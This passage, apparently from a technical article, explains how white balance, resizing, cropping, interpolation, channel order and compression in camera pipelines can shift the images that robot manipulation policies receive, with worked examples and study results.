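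The fit has 72 equations and nine unknowns, so it is a compromise between the patches. The team switched off auto-exposure and auto white balance on both cameras because a single matrix can only describe a fixed relationship.

### The grey-world rule

Gershon Buchsbaum published one of the simplest ways to estimate the light's colour in 1980. The grey-world rule has four steps:

1. Average the red, green and blue values over the whole linear image.
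2. Take that average as the colour of the light, on the assumption that the surfaces in a scene average out to grey.
3. Divide the green average by the red average to get the red gain, and by the blue average to get the blue gain.
4. Multiply every pixel by the gains.

A bare grey bench might have linear RGB values of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) under white light. A warmer lamp with 30% more red and 30% less blue changes these to (0.39, 0.3, 0.21). The rule gives a red gain of 0.77 and a blue gain of 1.43, which restore the original grey exactly.

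Now return to the white light and lay a red cloth with values (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) over 40% of the view. The channel averages become

red: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38,

green and blue: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22.

The red gain falls to 0.22 / 0.38 = 0.58 and the blue gain stays at 1. The bench turns cyan (0.17, 0.3, 0.3) and the cloth becomes a duller red (0.29, 0.1, 0.1), although the light has not changed.

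The following table compares the rule with fixed gains of 1, using gamma-encoded values for the bench on the 0 to 255 scale:

| Scene | Light | Bench with grey-world gains | Bench with fixed gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare bench | White | 148, 148, 148 | 148, 148, 148 |
| Bare bench | Warm | 148, 148, 148 | 166, 148, 125 |
| Red cloth over 40% | White | 115, 148, 148 | 148, 148, 148 |
| Red cloth over 40% | Warm | 115, 148, 148 | 166, 148, 125 |

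Grey-world gains make the bench's colour depend on the other objects in view instead of the lamp, while fixed gains do the opposite. Zivid's *Color Inconsistency (changing Ambient Light)*, a support page for industrial 3D cameras, describes the problem with fixed gains. Captures with identical settings have different colours as the surrounding light changes between 3200 and 6500 K (a lower colour temperature means a warmer light). Its remedy for older models is to recompute the colour balance from images of a white surface.

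The tint grows as the cloth fills more of the view. When the cloth fills 10% of the view, the bench's red value falls from 148 to 139. It falls to 131 at 20% and to 100 at 60%. A robot arm made of orange or blue plastic could have a similar effect, and the arm moves in and out of view during a task.

Commercial cameras use more robust rules than grey-world, but their makers seldom publish them, so the size of the effect has to be measured on each camera. A simple way is to tape a grey card to the bench and compare its red, green and blue values before and after laying a coloured cloth beside it, first with automatic white balance and then with fixed gains. The grey-world rule is still in use. For example, leggedrobotics' *raw image pipeline*, open-source software for processing RAW images on robots, offers it alongside learned methods.

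### Removing a tint afterwards

With a pure power-law tone curve, the tint in the cloth example would be easy to remove. The red value of every pixel falls to 78% of its correct level, on the bench and the cloth alike, so multiplying the finished red channel by 1.28 repairs the image. The colour matrix spoils this because it mixes the tinted channel with the other two. Take an invented but plausible matrix:

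red = 1.6*R* − 0.4*G* − 0.2*B*

green = −0.3*R* + 1.5*G* − 0.2*B*

blue = −0.5*G* + 1.5*B*

Each row of the colour correction matrix adds up to 1, so neutral grey stays unchanged. The tinted bench at (0.17, 0.3, 0.3) becomes (0.10, 0.34, 0.30), a stronger cyan. After gamma encoding, the bench's red value is 60% of its correct level and the cloth's is 76%, so no single multiplier can correct both.

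In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) found that multiplying the colour channels of finished photographs did not adequately correct their colours. They instead used a mapping with nine terms: the three channels, their squares and their products. They also argue that colour jitter, a common training technique that randomly changes the colours of images, imitates a camera's white-balance errors poorly and often produces colours that rarely occur in reality, such as green skin.

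### Newer estimators

Afifi and colleagues divide automatic white balance into statistical methods, such as grey-world, and learned methods, which are trained to predict the colour of the light from the colours in the image. Many learned methods start from a histogram of each pixel's red/green and blue/green ratios. In the cloth example, the histogram has one peak at (1, 1) for the bench and another at (5, 1) for the cloth. Grey-world merges them into an average of (1.73, 1). A learned method can in principle ignore the cloth's peak, because ordinary lamps and daylight are never that red.

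The usual measure of accuracy is the angle between the estimated and true colours of the light, treated as directions in red-green-blue space. For the cloth, the grey-world method's error is about 15 degrees.

Afifi and colleagues built a model with about 5,000 parameters that combines the histogram with the time of day, the phone's location, the gain and the exposure time. The time of day helps because daylight has a different range of colours at noon than at sunset. They trained and tested the model on 3,224 photographs from one smartphone model, and it matched or surpassed larger models. If a robot's camera used an estimator like this, a change in exposure could also alter the colours, because the gain and exposure time are inputs.

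*RL-AWB* (2026) keeps a statistical algorithm for night scenes but trains a second model to adjust its parameters for each image.

Commercial white-balance systems often aim for colours that people like rather than neutral greys, according to *Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences* (2025). In a test by Afifi and colleagues, 20 people chose between a neutral version of a photograph and one that a photographer had adjusted to look natural, and they preferred the adjusted version in 72% of trials. For a robot, consistent colours matter more than neutral or pleasing ones. A policy can learn to work with a bench that looks slightly warm if it always looks equally warm. *Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences* also notes that learned methods usually generalise poorly between sensors, so the same software may behave differently on another camera.

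### When a policy depends on colour

Colour shifts matter most when the task is to choose an object by its colour, especially among similar colours. The red gain of 0.58 from the cloth example leaves a red ball clearly red. But an orange block at (0.6, 0.25, 0.05) and a yellow one at (0.55, 0.45, 0.05) have red/green ratios of 2.4 and 1.2, and the same gain lowers the orange block's ratio to 1.4. That is closer to the yellow block's ratio in the training images than to the orange block's, so a policy that sorts them by colour could pick the wrong one.

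A policy can learn to use colour even when the task doesn't need it. If there is only one object to grasp, its shape and position are enough to identify it. But if every demonstration shows the same yellow pear on the same table under the same lamp, nothing in training discourages the network from locating the pear by its exact shade.

Many policies start from an image encoder (the part of the network that turns pixels into features) that was trained to classify photographs. Afifi and Brown showed in 2019 that networks trained this way are sensitive to white balance. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and imitated white-balance settings from 2850 to 7500 K in two photographic styles. Six well-known networks lost between 10 and 11 percentage points of accuracy. In one example, changing the colour temperature made a network label a bee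 as rapeseed. Networks that label each region of an image lost only 2 to 3 points.

Because the tints in that test were synthetic, the team also processed 518 RAW photographs through software that closely imitates a camera's pipeline. AlexNet, an early image classifier, scored 79.2% with correct automatic white balance and 73.4% with other settings. Training on images with realistic white-balance errors raised the score with other settings to 78.8%, only slightly more than the 77.9% from ordinary jitter of the three colour channels.

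Newer encoders have not removed the general problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common image edits, including brightness and contrast changes, and found them generally not robust. This is only indirect evidence about tints, and the direct evidence for robot policies is mixed. In simulations, Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that π0 and π0.5 were comparatively robust to colour changes, while another family of policies worked better with warm images than cool ones.

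### Robots under coloured light

Two real-robot studies with the same lead author, Shutong Jin, deliberately changed the colour of the light. The first, *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), trained policies on 200 demonstrations per task, recorded under white light with one external camera. One task was to pick up a plastic pear with a suction gripper and place it on a plate. The other was to fit a black square nut over a red peg. The study then tested the policies under six lighting conditions absent from the demonstrations, with 20 trials for each combination of task, light and training method.

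The table shows results for the basic policy, whose only image augmentation was random cropping. "Reach" means the gripper arrived at the object, and "full task" means the robot also picked it up and placed it correctly.

| Light | Pear: reach | Pear: full task | Nut: reach | Nut: full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, as in training | 100% | 60% | 100% | 85% |
| From the side, strong shadows | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
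| Blue highlight on part of the scene | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dim | 100% | 50% | 95% | 55% |
| Red | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Green | 15% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Blue | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The policy failed completely under every coloured light, even though neither task required it to choose between colours. It often moved straight to the plate or peg without touching the object. It also failed under the side light, where shadow was the main difficulty. The red, green and blue lights were intense (4,600 lux) and produced strong reflections on the pear and plate, so they changed more than colour.

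The paper does not state whether the camera's white balance and exposure were fixed or automatic, so it is unclear whether the failures came from the light, the camera's reaction to it, or both. The white balance mode may matter less for the pure colours. Under a red LED, for example, the green and blue channels contain almost no signal, so raising their gains mostly amplifies noise. Under a mild change, such as a warmer room lamp, automatic white balance could cancel most of the difference.

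The team chose red, green and blue because any coloured light is a combination of the three. Images taken under these lights add together in linear values, but success rates do not. The policy succeeded in 60% and 85% of trials under white light, which is also a combination of the three, so its failure under the pure colours is little evidence of how it would perform under a slightly yellow lamp.

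Colour jitter did not restore performance on the full task under any of the pure colours, though it raised some reaching scores, to 45% for the nut under blue light and 30% for the pear under red. The team's own method, RoLight, digitally relit ten demonstrations to match the six test conditions and added the results to the training data. Under the pure colours, its policies reached the object in 60% to 100% of trials but completed the task in at most 10%. Many failures ended with the gripper open just above the object. Because RoLight's training data included approximations of the test lighting, its scores measure adaptation to known lights, not robustness to new ones.

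Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLight*, had much tighter control over lighting and colour processing. They put the robot inside a curtained box with eight programmable lamps, recorded RAW images from the external camera and processed them with their own software. They set the white balance and colour matrix for these images from a colour chart photographed before each recording session, so the external camera had no automatic white balance to cancel a change in the light. The paper does not describe the wrist camera's white balance.

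For one task, the team trained a Diffusion Policy network to stack a red, a green and a blue cube in that order. The training light was purple, with equal red and blue and no green. They then halved the blue light, the light from the right, or all the light, with 20 rollouts in each condition. The table gives the share of rollouts that completed each stage and, in brackets, the average distance between the cube's predicted and actual positions when the gripper closed.

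| Light | Red cube | Green cube | Blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 80% (12 mm) | 70% (13 mm) | 70% (6 mm) |
| Blue halved | 80% (16 mm) | 40% (22 mm) | 40% (13 mm) |
| Light from the right halved | 55% (27 mm) | 30% (27 mm) | 10% (15 mm) |
| All light halved | 50% (25 mm) | 25% (19 mm) | 20% (16 mm) |

The team concludes that light affects the policy mainly by changing how accurately it locates objects. In most failures, the gripper missed the object and the robot continued the stacking motion without it. All the extra failures after the colour shift occurred at the green cube, which probably already looked very dark under the training light because that light contained no green.

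The colour shift caused the most consistent drop across the study's three tasks. On the cube task, however, it reduced success the least of the three shifts, even though the cubes differ in colour. Successes there fell from 14 to 8, with 20 rollouts per condition. This is weak evidence of an effect, because a gap at least that large would arise about 11% of the time if the light made no difference. The drops from the other two shifts are larger and harder to attribute to chance.

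*RoboAug* (2026) ran a wider test, covering ten tasks on two types of robot under 20 unfamiliar lighting conditions. Policies trained with GenAug, an earlier method that uses a generative model to vary the training images, did particularly badly under drastic changes in colour temperature, strong shadows and rapidly changing light. On one task, opening a pot of corn, they succeeded 30% of the time, against 75% for RoboAug's method. These averages combine every kind of lighting, so they do not isolate the effect of colour.

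### Small colour shifts with automatic white balance

Ordinary rooms produce milder changes than an LED panel. In the low-light experiment, Cowling left both cameras on automatic white balance and compared the colours of the images with those of the training recordings. For the front camera, the averages were:

| Measure | Training | Normal light (519 lux) | Low light (45 lux) |
|---|---|---|---|
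| Red / green | 1.047 | 1.063 | 1.047 |
| Blue / green | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.967 |
| Saturation | 0.110 | 0.162 | 0.103 |

The images from the dark room matched the training colours almost exactly. Those from the normally lit room were warmer and 47% more saturated, although the room's light level was close to that of the training recordings. A lux meter does not measure the colour of light, and unscreened daylight was entering the room that day. Success rates were nearly the same in both conditions, even though the robot had to tell a green ball from red ones.

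The experiment doesn't show how much white balance matters, because it had no comparison with fixed gains and the colour shifts were small. The blue/green ratio moved by 3.5%, compared with a 22% fall in the bench's red/green ratio in the cloth example. Averages over a whole frame can also miss the error that automatic white balance is most likely to introduce. The grey-world rule makes the linear averages of the red, green and blue channels equal in every frame, so they would be neutral with or without the red cloth, even though the bench turned from grey to cyan.

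## Resolution, cropping and resizing

Even if a camera's exposure and colours stay constant, software on the computer still reshapes each frame before the policy receives it. Webcams commonly deliver 640 × 480 pixels, and many VLAs take 224 × 224. The conversion code determines which part of the frame is kept, what proportions it has and how the new pixels are computed. A library update or a rewritten script can change any of these for every image.

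### Fitting a wide frame into a square

Stretching a 640 × 480 frame to 224 × 224 shrinks the width by a factor of 2.86 and the height by 2.14, so the whole frame fits but objects look too narrow. Padding shrinks both by 2.86 and adds 28 black rows above the picture and 28 below. A centre crop discards 80 columns on each side, a quarter of the width in total, and shrinks the remaining 480 × 480 square.

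Suppose a camera looks straight down from 600 millimetres above a bench, and each pixel of its 640 × 480 frame spans one millimetre of the bench. A block lies 160 millimetres to the right of the image centre and 120 millimetres below it.

| Method | A 40-pixel square becomes | One input pixel spans (width × height) | Position of the block (column, row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch | 14 × 19 | 2.9 × 2.1 mm | 168, 168 |
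| Pad | 14 × 14 | 2.9 × 2.9 mm | 168, 154 |
| Centre crop | 19 × 19 | 2.1 × 2.1 mm | 187, 168 |

The standard pinhole model of a camera explains the differences. A point at sideways distance *X* from the camera's axis and depth *Z* appears in column

*u* = *f* *X* / *Z* + *c*,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *c* is the column of the image centre. Rows follow the same rule with their own *f* and *c*. The example camera has *f* = 600 in both directions. Stretching changes this to 210 for columns and 280 for rows, padding gives 210 for both and cropping gives 280 for both. The policy never receives *f* as a number, but its demonstrations pair pixel positions with arm positions, and that pairing depends on *f*.

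If a policy trained on padded images receives cropped ones, the block appears 19 columns and 14 rows from its expected position. With the pixel-to-position mapping it learned, the policy would place the block 53 millimetres too far right and 40 millimetres too far down. Everything also looks a third larger, so a policy that judges depth from apparent size would place the bench 450 millimetres away instead of 600. In the RoboLight cube-stacking test, the gripper missed many more cubes when errors averaged only about 25 millimetres.

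These errors are a worst case because they assume the policy relies only on where the block is in the image. The gripper usually appears in the same image, and when it reaches the block the two coincide under all three methods. A policy that moves to close the gap between them in the image can therefore correct itself on the way, but a policy that has learned which arm position goes with which pixel has no such correction. It is hard to predict how much a given network relies on each strategy.

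Distorting images need not harm a policy if the distortion is the same in training and deployment. The preprocessing in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) reduces frames from 1,280 × 720 pixels to 106 × 90, which shrinks the width by a factor of 12 and the height by 8. The policy trains and runs on these squeezed images. In *SPEAR-1*, Nikolov, Albanese and colleagues (2025) crop or pad images instead of stretching them. Their VLA contains a network that estimates depth from a single image, and stretching changes the camera geometry and worsens those estimates.

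Software packages resize images differently by default. TensorFlow's resizing function does not preserve the aspect ratio unless the programmer asks for it. NVIDIA's image encoder for robots has a setting, on by default, that adds black bars. According to a reply in the forum thread *Isaac_ros_dnn_image_encoder cropping method*, turning this setting off removes the bars and distorts the picture. The user who asked had been unable to tell from the documentation which of the two the encoder did.

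Two programs can also pad the same image differently. openpi is Physical Intelligence's published code for its π0 models, and the copy of its resizing function on Hugging Face's *image tools* page splits the black rows evenly between top and bottom. The π0 code in OpenTau, another training package, puts all the padding on the left and top. A 640 × 480 frame therefore sits 28 pixels lower in OpenTau's input than in openpi's, which corresponds to 80 millimetres in the bench example. This doesn't affect a team that trains and runs its policy in OpenTau, but moving a trained network from one program to the other would shift every image unless other code compensates.

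### Crops added during training

Many teams crop each training image in a slightly different place so that the policy tolerates small shifts. The crop used in operation then has to match the training crops. Some versions of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, were fine-tuned with random crops, and according to the model card for one of them, "center cropping should be applied at inference time". The evaluation notes for LightVLA, which uses a similar script, give the crop size as 90% of the image area in every training sample.

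After such a crop, the software enlarges the image back to its original size. The copy of OpenVLA's evaluation code in Hugging Face's *openvla_utils.py* also does this after the centre crop. A crop with 90% of the area has about 95% of the width and height, so objects in the training images appear about 5% larger than in the full frame. Without the centre crop at evaluation, a point that should be 100 pixels from the centre is only 95 pixels away, and the policy receives images at a scale it was not trained on.

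Users can easily omit the centre crop by accident, and the wrong setting doesn't cause a crash. A comment marked "IMPORTANT" in Hugging Face's *run_oc_model_sample.py*, a script based on OpenVLA's, tells users to turn on the crop if the model was fine-tuned with augmentations. PyTorch's *OpenVLAImagePreprocessor*, which imitates OpenVLA's evaluation steps for users of PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, leaves the crop off by default.

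openpi follows a different convention. For cameras that are not on the wrist, the training code in Hugging Face's *preprocessing_pytorch.py* cuts a random 212 × 212 window from each 224 × 224 image, enlarges it and rotates it by up to 5 degrees. When the policy runs, the same code skips all of this and passes on the full image. openpi therefore has the roughly 5% change of scale that the OpenVLA instructions are meant to prevent. The code contains no measurement of what this costs, and a large pretrained model may hardly notice it. An engineer who adds a centre crop to openpi or removes one from OpenVLA departs from how each project runs its own models, and only rollouts can show whether the change helps.

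Random crops protect only against small shifts. The openpi crop window moves at most 6 pixels from the center, and the rotation moves points near the edge by about 10 pixels. The 28-pixel difference between the two padding methods is well outside that range.

### The camera can crop too

Many sensors have several readout modes. To produce a 640 × 480 frame, a sensor with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels might read a central area of 1,440 × 1,080 and shrink it by 2.25, or read 1,280 × 960 and combine each two-by-two block of pixels. Both frames have similar brightness and the same dimensions, so a program that checks only the frame size accepts either.

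The smaller area makes everything in the frame 12.5% larger. In the bench example, the focal length rises from 600 to 675 pixels, and the block's distance from the centre column rises from 160 frame pixels to 180. A policy trained on the wider view would locate the block 20 millimetres too far from the centre. Objects near the edge of the bench disappear from the frame. A driver can select a different mode after a reset or update, and the easiest way to notice is to compare fixed features near the border of a new frame with those in a saved frame from the demonstrations.

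### Interpolation and antialiasing

Even when two programs agree on the geometry, they may compute different pixel values. Bilinear interpolation makes each new pixel a weighted average of the original pixels around it, with closer ones weighted more. This works well for enlarging. When an image shrinks by a large factor, the simplest version still averages only the four nearest pixels, so fine detail disappears or turns into false patterns, an effect called aliasing. Antialiasing prevents this by averaging over a wider area, in proportion to the shrinking factor.

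Shrinking a row of eight pixels to two illustrates the difference. The row shows a pale bench (value 200) crossed by a dark cable (value 20) that is one pixel wide.

| Position of the cable | Simple bilinear | Bilinear with antialiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Third pixel | 110, 200 | 155, 194 |
| Fourth pixel | 200, 200 | 168, 181 |

The simple method averages the second and third pixels for its first output and the sixth and seventh for its second, so the cable vanishes when it is on the fourth pixel. The antialiased method gives weight to six of the eight pixels for each output, so the cable stays visible but faint. Moving the cable one pixel changes the first output by 90 levels with the simple method and by 13 with antialiasing. With the simple method, thin objects seen by a wrist camera can therefore flicker as the arm moves.

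Simple bilinear interpolation uses only 49% of the original pixels when it shrinks a 640 × 480 frame to 224 × 168, and 12% when it shrinks a 1,280 × 720 frame to 224 × 126. Choosing a higher camera resolution can therefore make the policy's input worse if the code does not antialias.

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, compared the resizing functions of common libraries. Pillow, the usual Python imaging library, reduced aliasing by widening its filter in proportion to the shrinking factor. OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch did not do this by default, and a circle shrunk by a factor of eight came out jagged. When the team shrank photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels, hair and glasses looked noisier without antialiasing, and an image classifier's internal features differed between libraries. The paper aimed to make comparisons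 of image generators fairer, and it does not show how much these differences would affect a robot's performance.

Libraries still differ in whether they antialias by default. PyTorch's interpolation function does not, though according to its documentation, turning antialiasing on can reproduce Pillow's result when shrinking an image. JAX, Google's numerical library, has it on by default. In the forum thread *Torchvision.transforms.functional.resize bilinear incorrect results*, a user thought torchvision's resize function was faulty because its output matched neither their own calculation nor TensorFlow's, and the reply suggested enabling antialiasing.

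openpi inherits this difference. Its JAX version of the resizing function uses JAX's default and its PyTorch version uses PyTorch's, so the same 640 × 480 frame gives two different inputs. The effect disappears if the robot's own program has already shrunk the frames to 224 × 224. The guide *Running openpi models remotely*, in a copy hosted by Hugging Face, recommends exactly this and supplies a function for it "so you match the training routines". If someone skips that function and sends full-size frames to the PyTorch preprocessing, the software shrinks them itself and records the fact only as a routine line in the log. A missing camera image, by contrast, stops the program with an error.

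LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source library for robot learning, contains its own versions of the π0 models. According to LeRobot's model card for π0, the implementation follows the original code for compatibility. For a related model, π0-FAST, a code change preserved in D-Robotics' *Support for PI0+FAST (#921)* pads images to 224 × 224 and adds an option, "interpolate_like_pi", which is off by default. The name suggests that the default interpolation differs from the original.

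In *Porting Pi0-FAST to LeRobot from JAX to PyTorch*, a developer working on that port reported a mean squared error of 0.14 for the PyTorch version and 0.01 for the JAX version on an example from a robot dataset. The post lists training inconsistencies and implementation differences as possible causes and does not mention resizing. The gap is therefore not evidence about interpolation, but it shows that two versions of the same model can differ widely for reasons not yet identified.

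The most direct report of harm comes from outside robotics. *Why bilinear scaling of images with PIL and pytorch produces different results?* describes a vision model that was trained on images shrunk with Pillow and lost accuracy when it was run on images shrunk with PyTorch's bilinear function. The post gives no figures. Both functions are called "bilinear", so the two pipelines would look identical in a configuration file.

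The best protection is to save a few raw frames and the exact arrays the policy received from them during training, then compare new software's output with those arrays pixel by pixel. A paper can help by naming the filter. *GenPA* (2026), for example, specifies bilinear interpolation with antialiasing for the resizing in its training augmentation. PyTorch's OpenVLA preprocessor reproduces a JPEG encode and decode, a shrink with a Lanczos filter (which averages over a wider area than bilinear), the optional centre crop and a final resize, in that order. One of its four implementations uses a faster bicubic filter, so even the choice of implementation can alter the pixels.

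### Swapped channels and wrong value ranges

Some libraries, including OpenCV, load images with the blue channel first, while most networks expect red first. In *Discrepancy between predictions, could use some guidance*, a user of an online vision service reports getting much lower confidence from a model in code than in the service's own app, and asks which channel order the model expects. The thread does not establish that channel order was the cause.

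Swapped red and blue channels are easy to miss on a robot. An orange block with values (0.6, 0.25, 0.05) becomes strong blue (0.05, 0.25, 0.6), but a grey bench, a black gripper and a white wall look the same. Checking the average brightness of a mostly grey scene would find almost nothing. Holding a red object in front of the camera reveals the swap, because the object's largest value should be in the channel that the network treats as red.

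If the demonstrations had the wrong channel order, the policy learned from images in which tomatoes look blue, and correcting the order only at deployment would break the policy. The training images would also have to be corrected and the policy retrained. The same reasoning applies to Cowling's flicker setting.

An incorrect value range causes a more drastic failure. openpi's resizing function requires floating-point images to have values between −1 and 1, and it clips anything outside that range without a warning. The table shows what the function does to the grey patch from the earlier pipeline example, which has an encoded value of 117.

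| Range of the image supplied | Value of the patch | Value after resizing | Equivalent brightness (0–255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1, as required | −0.08 | −0.08 | 117 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 186 |
| 0 to 255 | 117 | 1 | 255 |

Floating-point pixel values from 0 to 1 turn black into mid-grey and make the picture look washed out, while values from 0 to 255 turn almost the entire image white. Whole numbers from 0 to 255 avoid the ambiguity because the function handles them separately, and the openpi guide recommends always sending images in that format.

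PyTorch's OpenVLA preprocessor guesses the range of floating-point images. It assumes 0 to 1 if the largest value is at most 1, and 0 to 255 otherwise. This usually works, but the documentation calls such inputs ambiguous. For instance, a camera still adjusting its exposure at start-up could produce a nearly black frame in which no pixel exceeds 1 out of 255, and the preprocessor would turn it into a bright one.

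### Tests of input resolution

Nikolov and colleagues trained one version of their VLA on square 224 × 224 images and another on 280 × 210 images, which keep the camera's 4:3 aspect ratio and have 17% more pixels. They tested both on SIMPLER, a simulated copy of a small robot arm's workspace.

| Task | 224 × 224 | 280 × 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrot on plate | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Eggplant in basket | 70.8% | 75.0% |
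| Spoon on towel | 79.1% | 83.3% |
| Green block on yellow block | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Average | 57.25% | 58.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 24 rollouts per task, so the two averages would differ by one rollout in 96. The team concludes that the choice between square and 4:3 images has no significant effect, but with so few rollouts, the test could not detect a modest difference in either direction.

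More importantly, each version ran at the resolution it was trained on. The result therefore shows that a policy can learn equally well from either format, but not that a policy trained on one would work with the other, as it would have to after a software change. Objects would then appear at different sizes and positions in the network's input, as in the bench example.

*EgoThumb* (2026) describes a wearable extra robotic thumb controlled by a policy that receives cropped camera images. When the team trained and ran the policy on uncropped frames instead, it never succeeded, which they attribute to the network overfitting to the background. Framing clearly affected what the policy could learn from that dataset, but training and use matched in this test as well, so it doesn't show what happens when the framing changes after training.

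There is less evidence about changing resolution after training. *SPEAR-1* labels its training images with MoGe, an already trained depth-estimation network. The team found that the scale of MoGe's depths varied with the size of the input image, so they resized every image to 840 × 630 before labelling it. The paper gives no figures for this effect, and MoGe is not a robot policy.

*LaST-HD* (2026) keeps the original input size when fine-tuning π0.5 as a precaution, because a change "may disrupt the visual representations learned during pre-training", but it does not measure this effect. Neither paper runs a trained policy at a second resolution, although doing so in a simulator such as SIMPLER would require no new hardware or retraining, only a different resizing step before the network.

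## Image and video compression

Compression reduces the amount of data in an image by discarding detail that people rarely notice. A robot's images can be compressed inside the camera, in the files that store the demonstrations, and on the network link to a remote computer that runs the policy. A change in compression at any of these points alters the pixels a policy receives, even if exposure, colour and image size stay the same.

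An uncompressed 640 × 480 frame with 8 bits for each of three colours takes 7.4 million bits, so three cameras at 30 frames a second produce 664 Mbit/s. USB 2.0, which many webcams use, has a nominal limit of 480 Mbit/s and carries less than that in practice.

| Format | Bits per pixel | One camera | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RGB | 24 | 221 Mbit/s | 664 Mbit/s |
| YUYV | 16 | 147 Mbit/s | 442 Mbit/s |
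| JPEG at quality 95 | about 1.9 | 18 Mbit/s | 52 Mbit/s |

In *Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026) measured the JPEG figure on images from their own robot. Quality 95 is the default in ROS 2, which is widely used robot software.

Webcams usually offer both MJPEG and YUYV. MJPEG (motion JPEG) sends each frame as a separate JPEG. YUYV, the usual "uncompressed" format, keeps a brightness value for every pixel but only one pair of colour values for every two pixels, so it also discards some colour detail. A USB 2.0 connection can easily carry video from one YUYV camera at 640 × 480, but probably not from three. A team that adds a third camera may therefore have to switch all of them to MJPEG, which changes the images from the two cameras the policy already uses.

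### What JPEG discards

A JPEG encoder works in five steps:

1. It converts red, green and blue into luma (brightness) and two chroma channels, which describe how far the colour departs from grey.
2. It usually halves the width and height of the chroma channels by averaging each 2 × 2 group of pixels, a scheme called 4:2:0.
3. It divides each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and rewrites each block as 64 coefficients. One gives the block's average, and the others give the strength of stripe-like patterns from coarse to fine.
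4. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are larger for fine patterns, and a lower quality setting makes all of them larger.
5. It packs the whole numbers into fewer bits without further loss.

Chroma averaging and rounding cause nearly all the damage. If a red cable one pixel wide, with RGB values (200, 40, 40), crosses a grey bench at (148, 148, 148), chroma averaging turns the cable a dull red (144, 64, 64) and a strip of bench beside it pink (204, 124, 124), without changing the brightness of either.

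Rounding removes faint texture. Take a cloth whose columns of pixels alternate between 117 and 123. The coefficient for the finest stripes is 21.7. With the example step sizes in the JPEG standard, as the common libjpeg software scales them, the result depends on the quality setting:

| Quality | Step size | Stored number | Coefficient after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 75 | 31 | 1 | 31 |
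| 50 | 61 | 0 | 0 |

At quality 50 the pattern's weaker coefficients also round to zero, so the cloth becomes a uniform pixel value of 120. At quality 75 the finest stripes remain but are 43% too strong. The encoder rounds each block separately, so smooth shading can break into visible squares. Sharp edges can also gain faint ripples on either side.

The policy's resizing hides much of the damage from compression. A compressed 640 × 480 frame still has 320 × 240 chroma values, more than the 224 × 168 pixels the picture occupies after shrinking and padding. The damage is greater if software shrinks the frame to 256 × 256 before compressing it, because only 128 × 128 chroma values remain and each 8 × 8 block covers 1/32 of the picture's width instead of 1/80.

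### What video codecs discard

A codec is a matched encoder and decoder. Video codecs such as H.264, HEVC (also called H.265) and AV1 transform and round blocks much as JPEG does, but they save most of their bits by using the similarity between frames. The encoder sends a complete frame, called a keyframe, from time to time. For the frames in between, it describes each block as a shifted copy of part of an earlier decoded frame, then rounds and sends the difference between the copy and the actual block. If the difference rounds to zero, the decoder repeats the old pixels.

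Quantization removes small changes over time as well as fine detail. If a bench slowly darkens as a cloud passes, and the codec rounds each block's average coefficient (eight times the block's mean brightness) to a multiple of 40, the decoded bench stays the same until the true brightness has moved by 2.5 levels, then jumps by 5. Sensor noise also mostly vanishes, because it changes each block only slightly from frame to frame. At very low bitrates, a moving gripper can leave smears behind it, and the whole picture can shift visibly at each keyframe.

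Software usually controls the compression of stored video with a constant rate factor (CRF), a quality setting in which higher numbers give smaller files. The codec and CRF do not fully determine the result. *Robo-DM* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compressed a large set of robot demonstrations to 5.3 GB using AV1 at a CRF of 30. LeRobot, with the same codec and CRF, produced 16.3 GB, even though its conversion left out some of the original data. The two programs may store keyframes at different intervals, which would affect both file size and image quality.

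Decoding can also introduce a colour error. Two common standards use different constants to convert between RGB and the luma and chroma channels. If a program encodes the red cable's colour with the older standard and decodes it with the newer one, (200, 40, 40) becomes (214, 55, 38), a slightly more orange red. When this happens only to the stored training video, the policy learns colours that the live camera does not produce.

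### Matched and mismatched compression

The effect on a policy depends on whether the training images, the live images or both went through compression.

| Compressed images | Typical cause | Difference between training and live images |
|---|---|---|
| Training and live | An MJPEG camera records the demonstrations and later runs the robot | None from compression, if the quality is the same |
| Training only | The live camera feeds the policy directly, but the demonstrations are video files | Live images have noise and texture that the training images lack |
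| Live only | A team trains on simulated or losslessly stored images, then uses MJPEG or a network link | Live images have artefacts and less detail |

There are few direct tests of matched compression. Like consistent stretching, it should do little harm if enough detail survives. The match can still fail because some cameras lower their JPEG quality when the scene becomes cluttered, to keep frames within a size limit. A robot can also fit two rows of the table. For example, if training frames from an MJPEG camera are stored as AV1 video, they have passed through two lossy codecs, while live frames pass through only one.

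Some software applies the missing compression when the policy runs, as PyTorch's OpenVLA preprocessor does for JPEG. The compression in stored video is harder to reproduce, because an encoder with the complete file can use later frames to predict earlier ones, whereas a live system would have to wait for those frames.

### Compressed training data

In the low-light experiment by Cowling, the recorded video had lost most of its sensor noise, but the policies received uncompressed frames when they ran. This mismatch is larger in dim light. A mid-grey pixel with an encoded value of 117 fluctuates by about half a level if it collects 10,000 photons and by about 5 levels if it collects 100. For a policy trained on smooth video, live images from a dim room are therefore likely to differ more from the training data than those from a bright room, even if auto-exposure keeps the average brightness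 constant.

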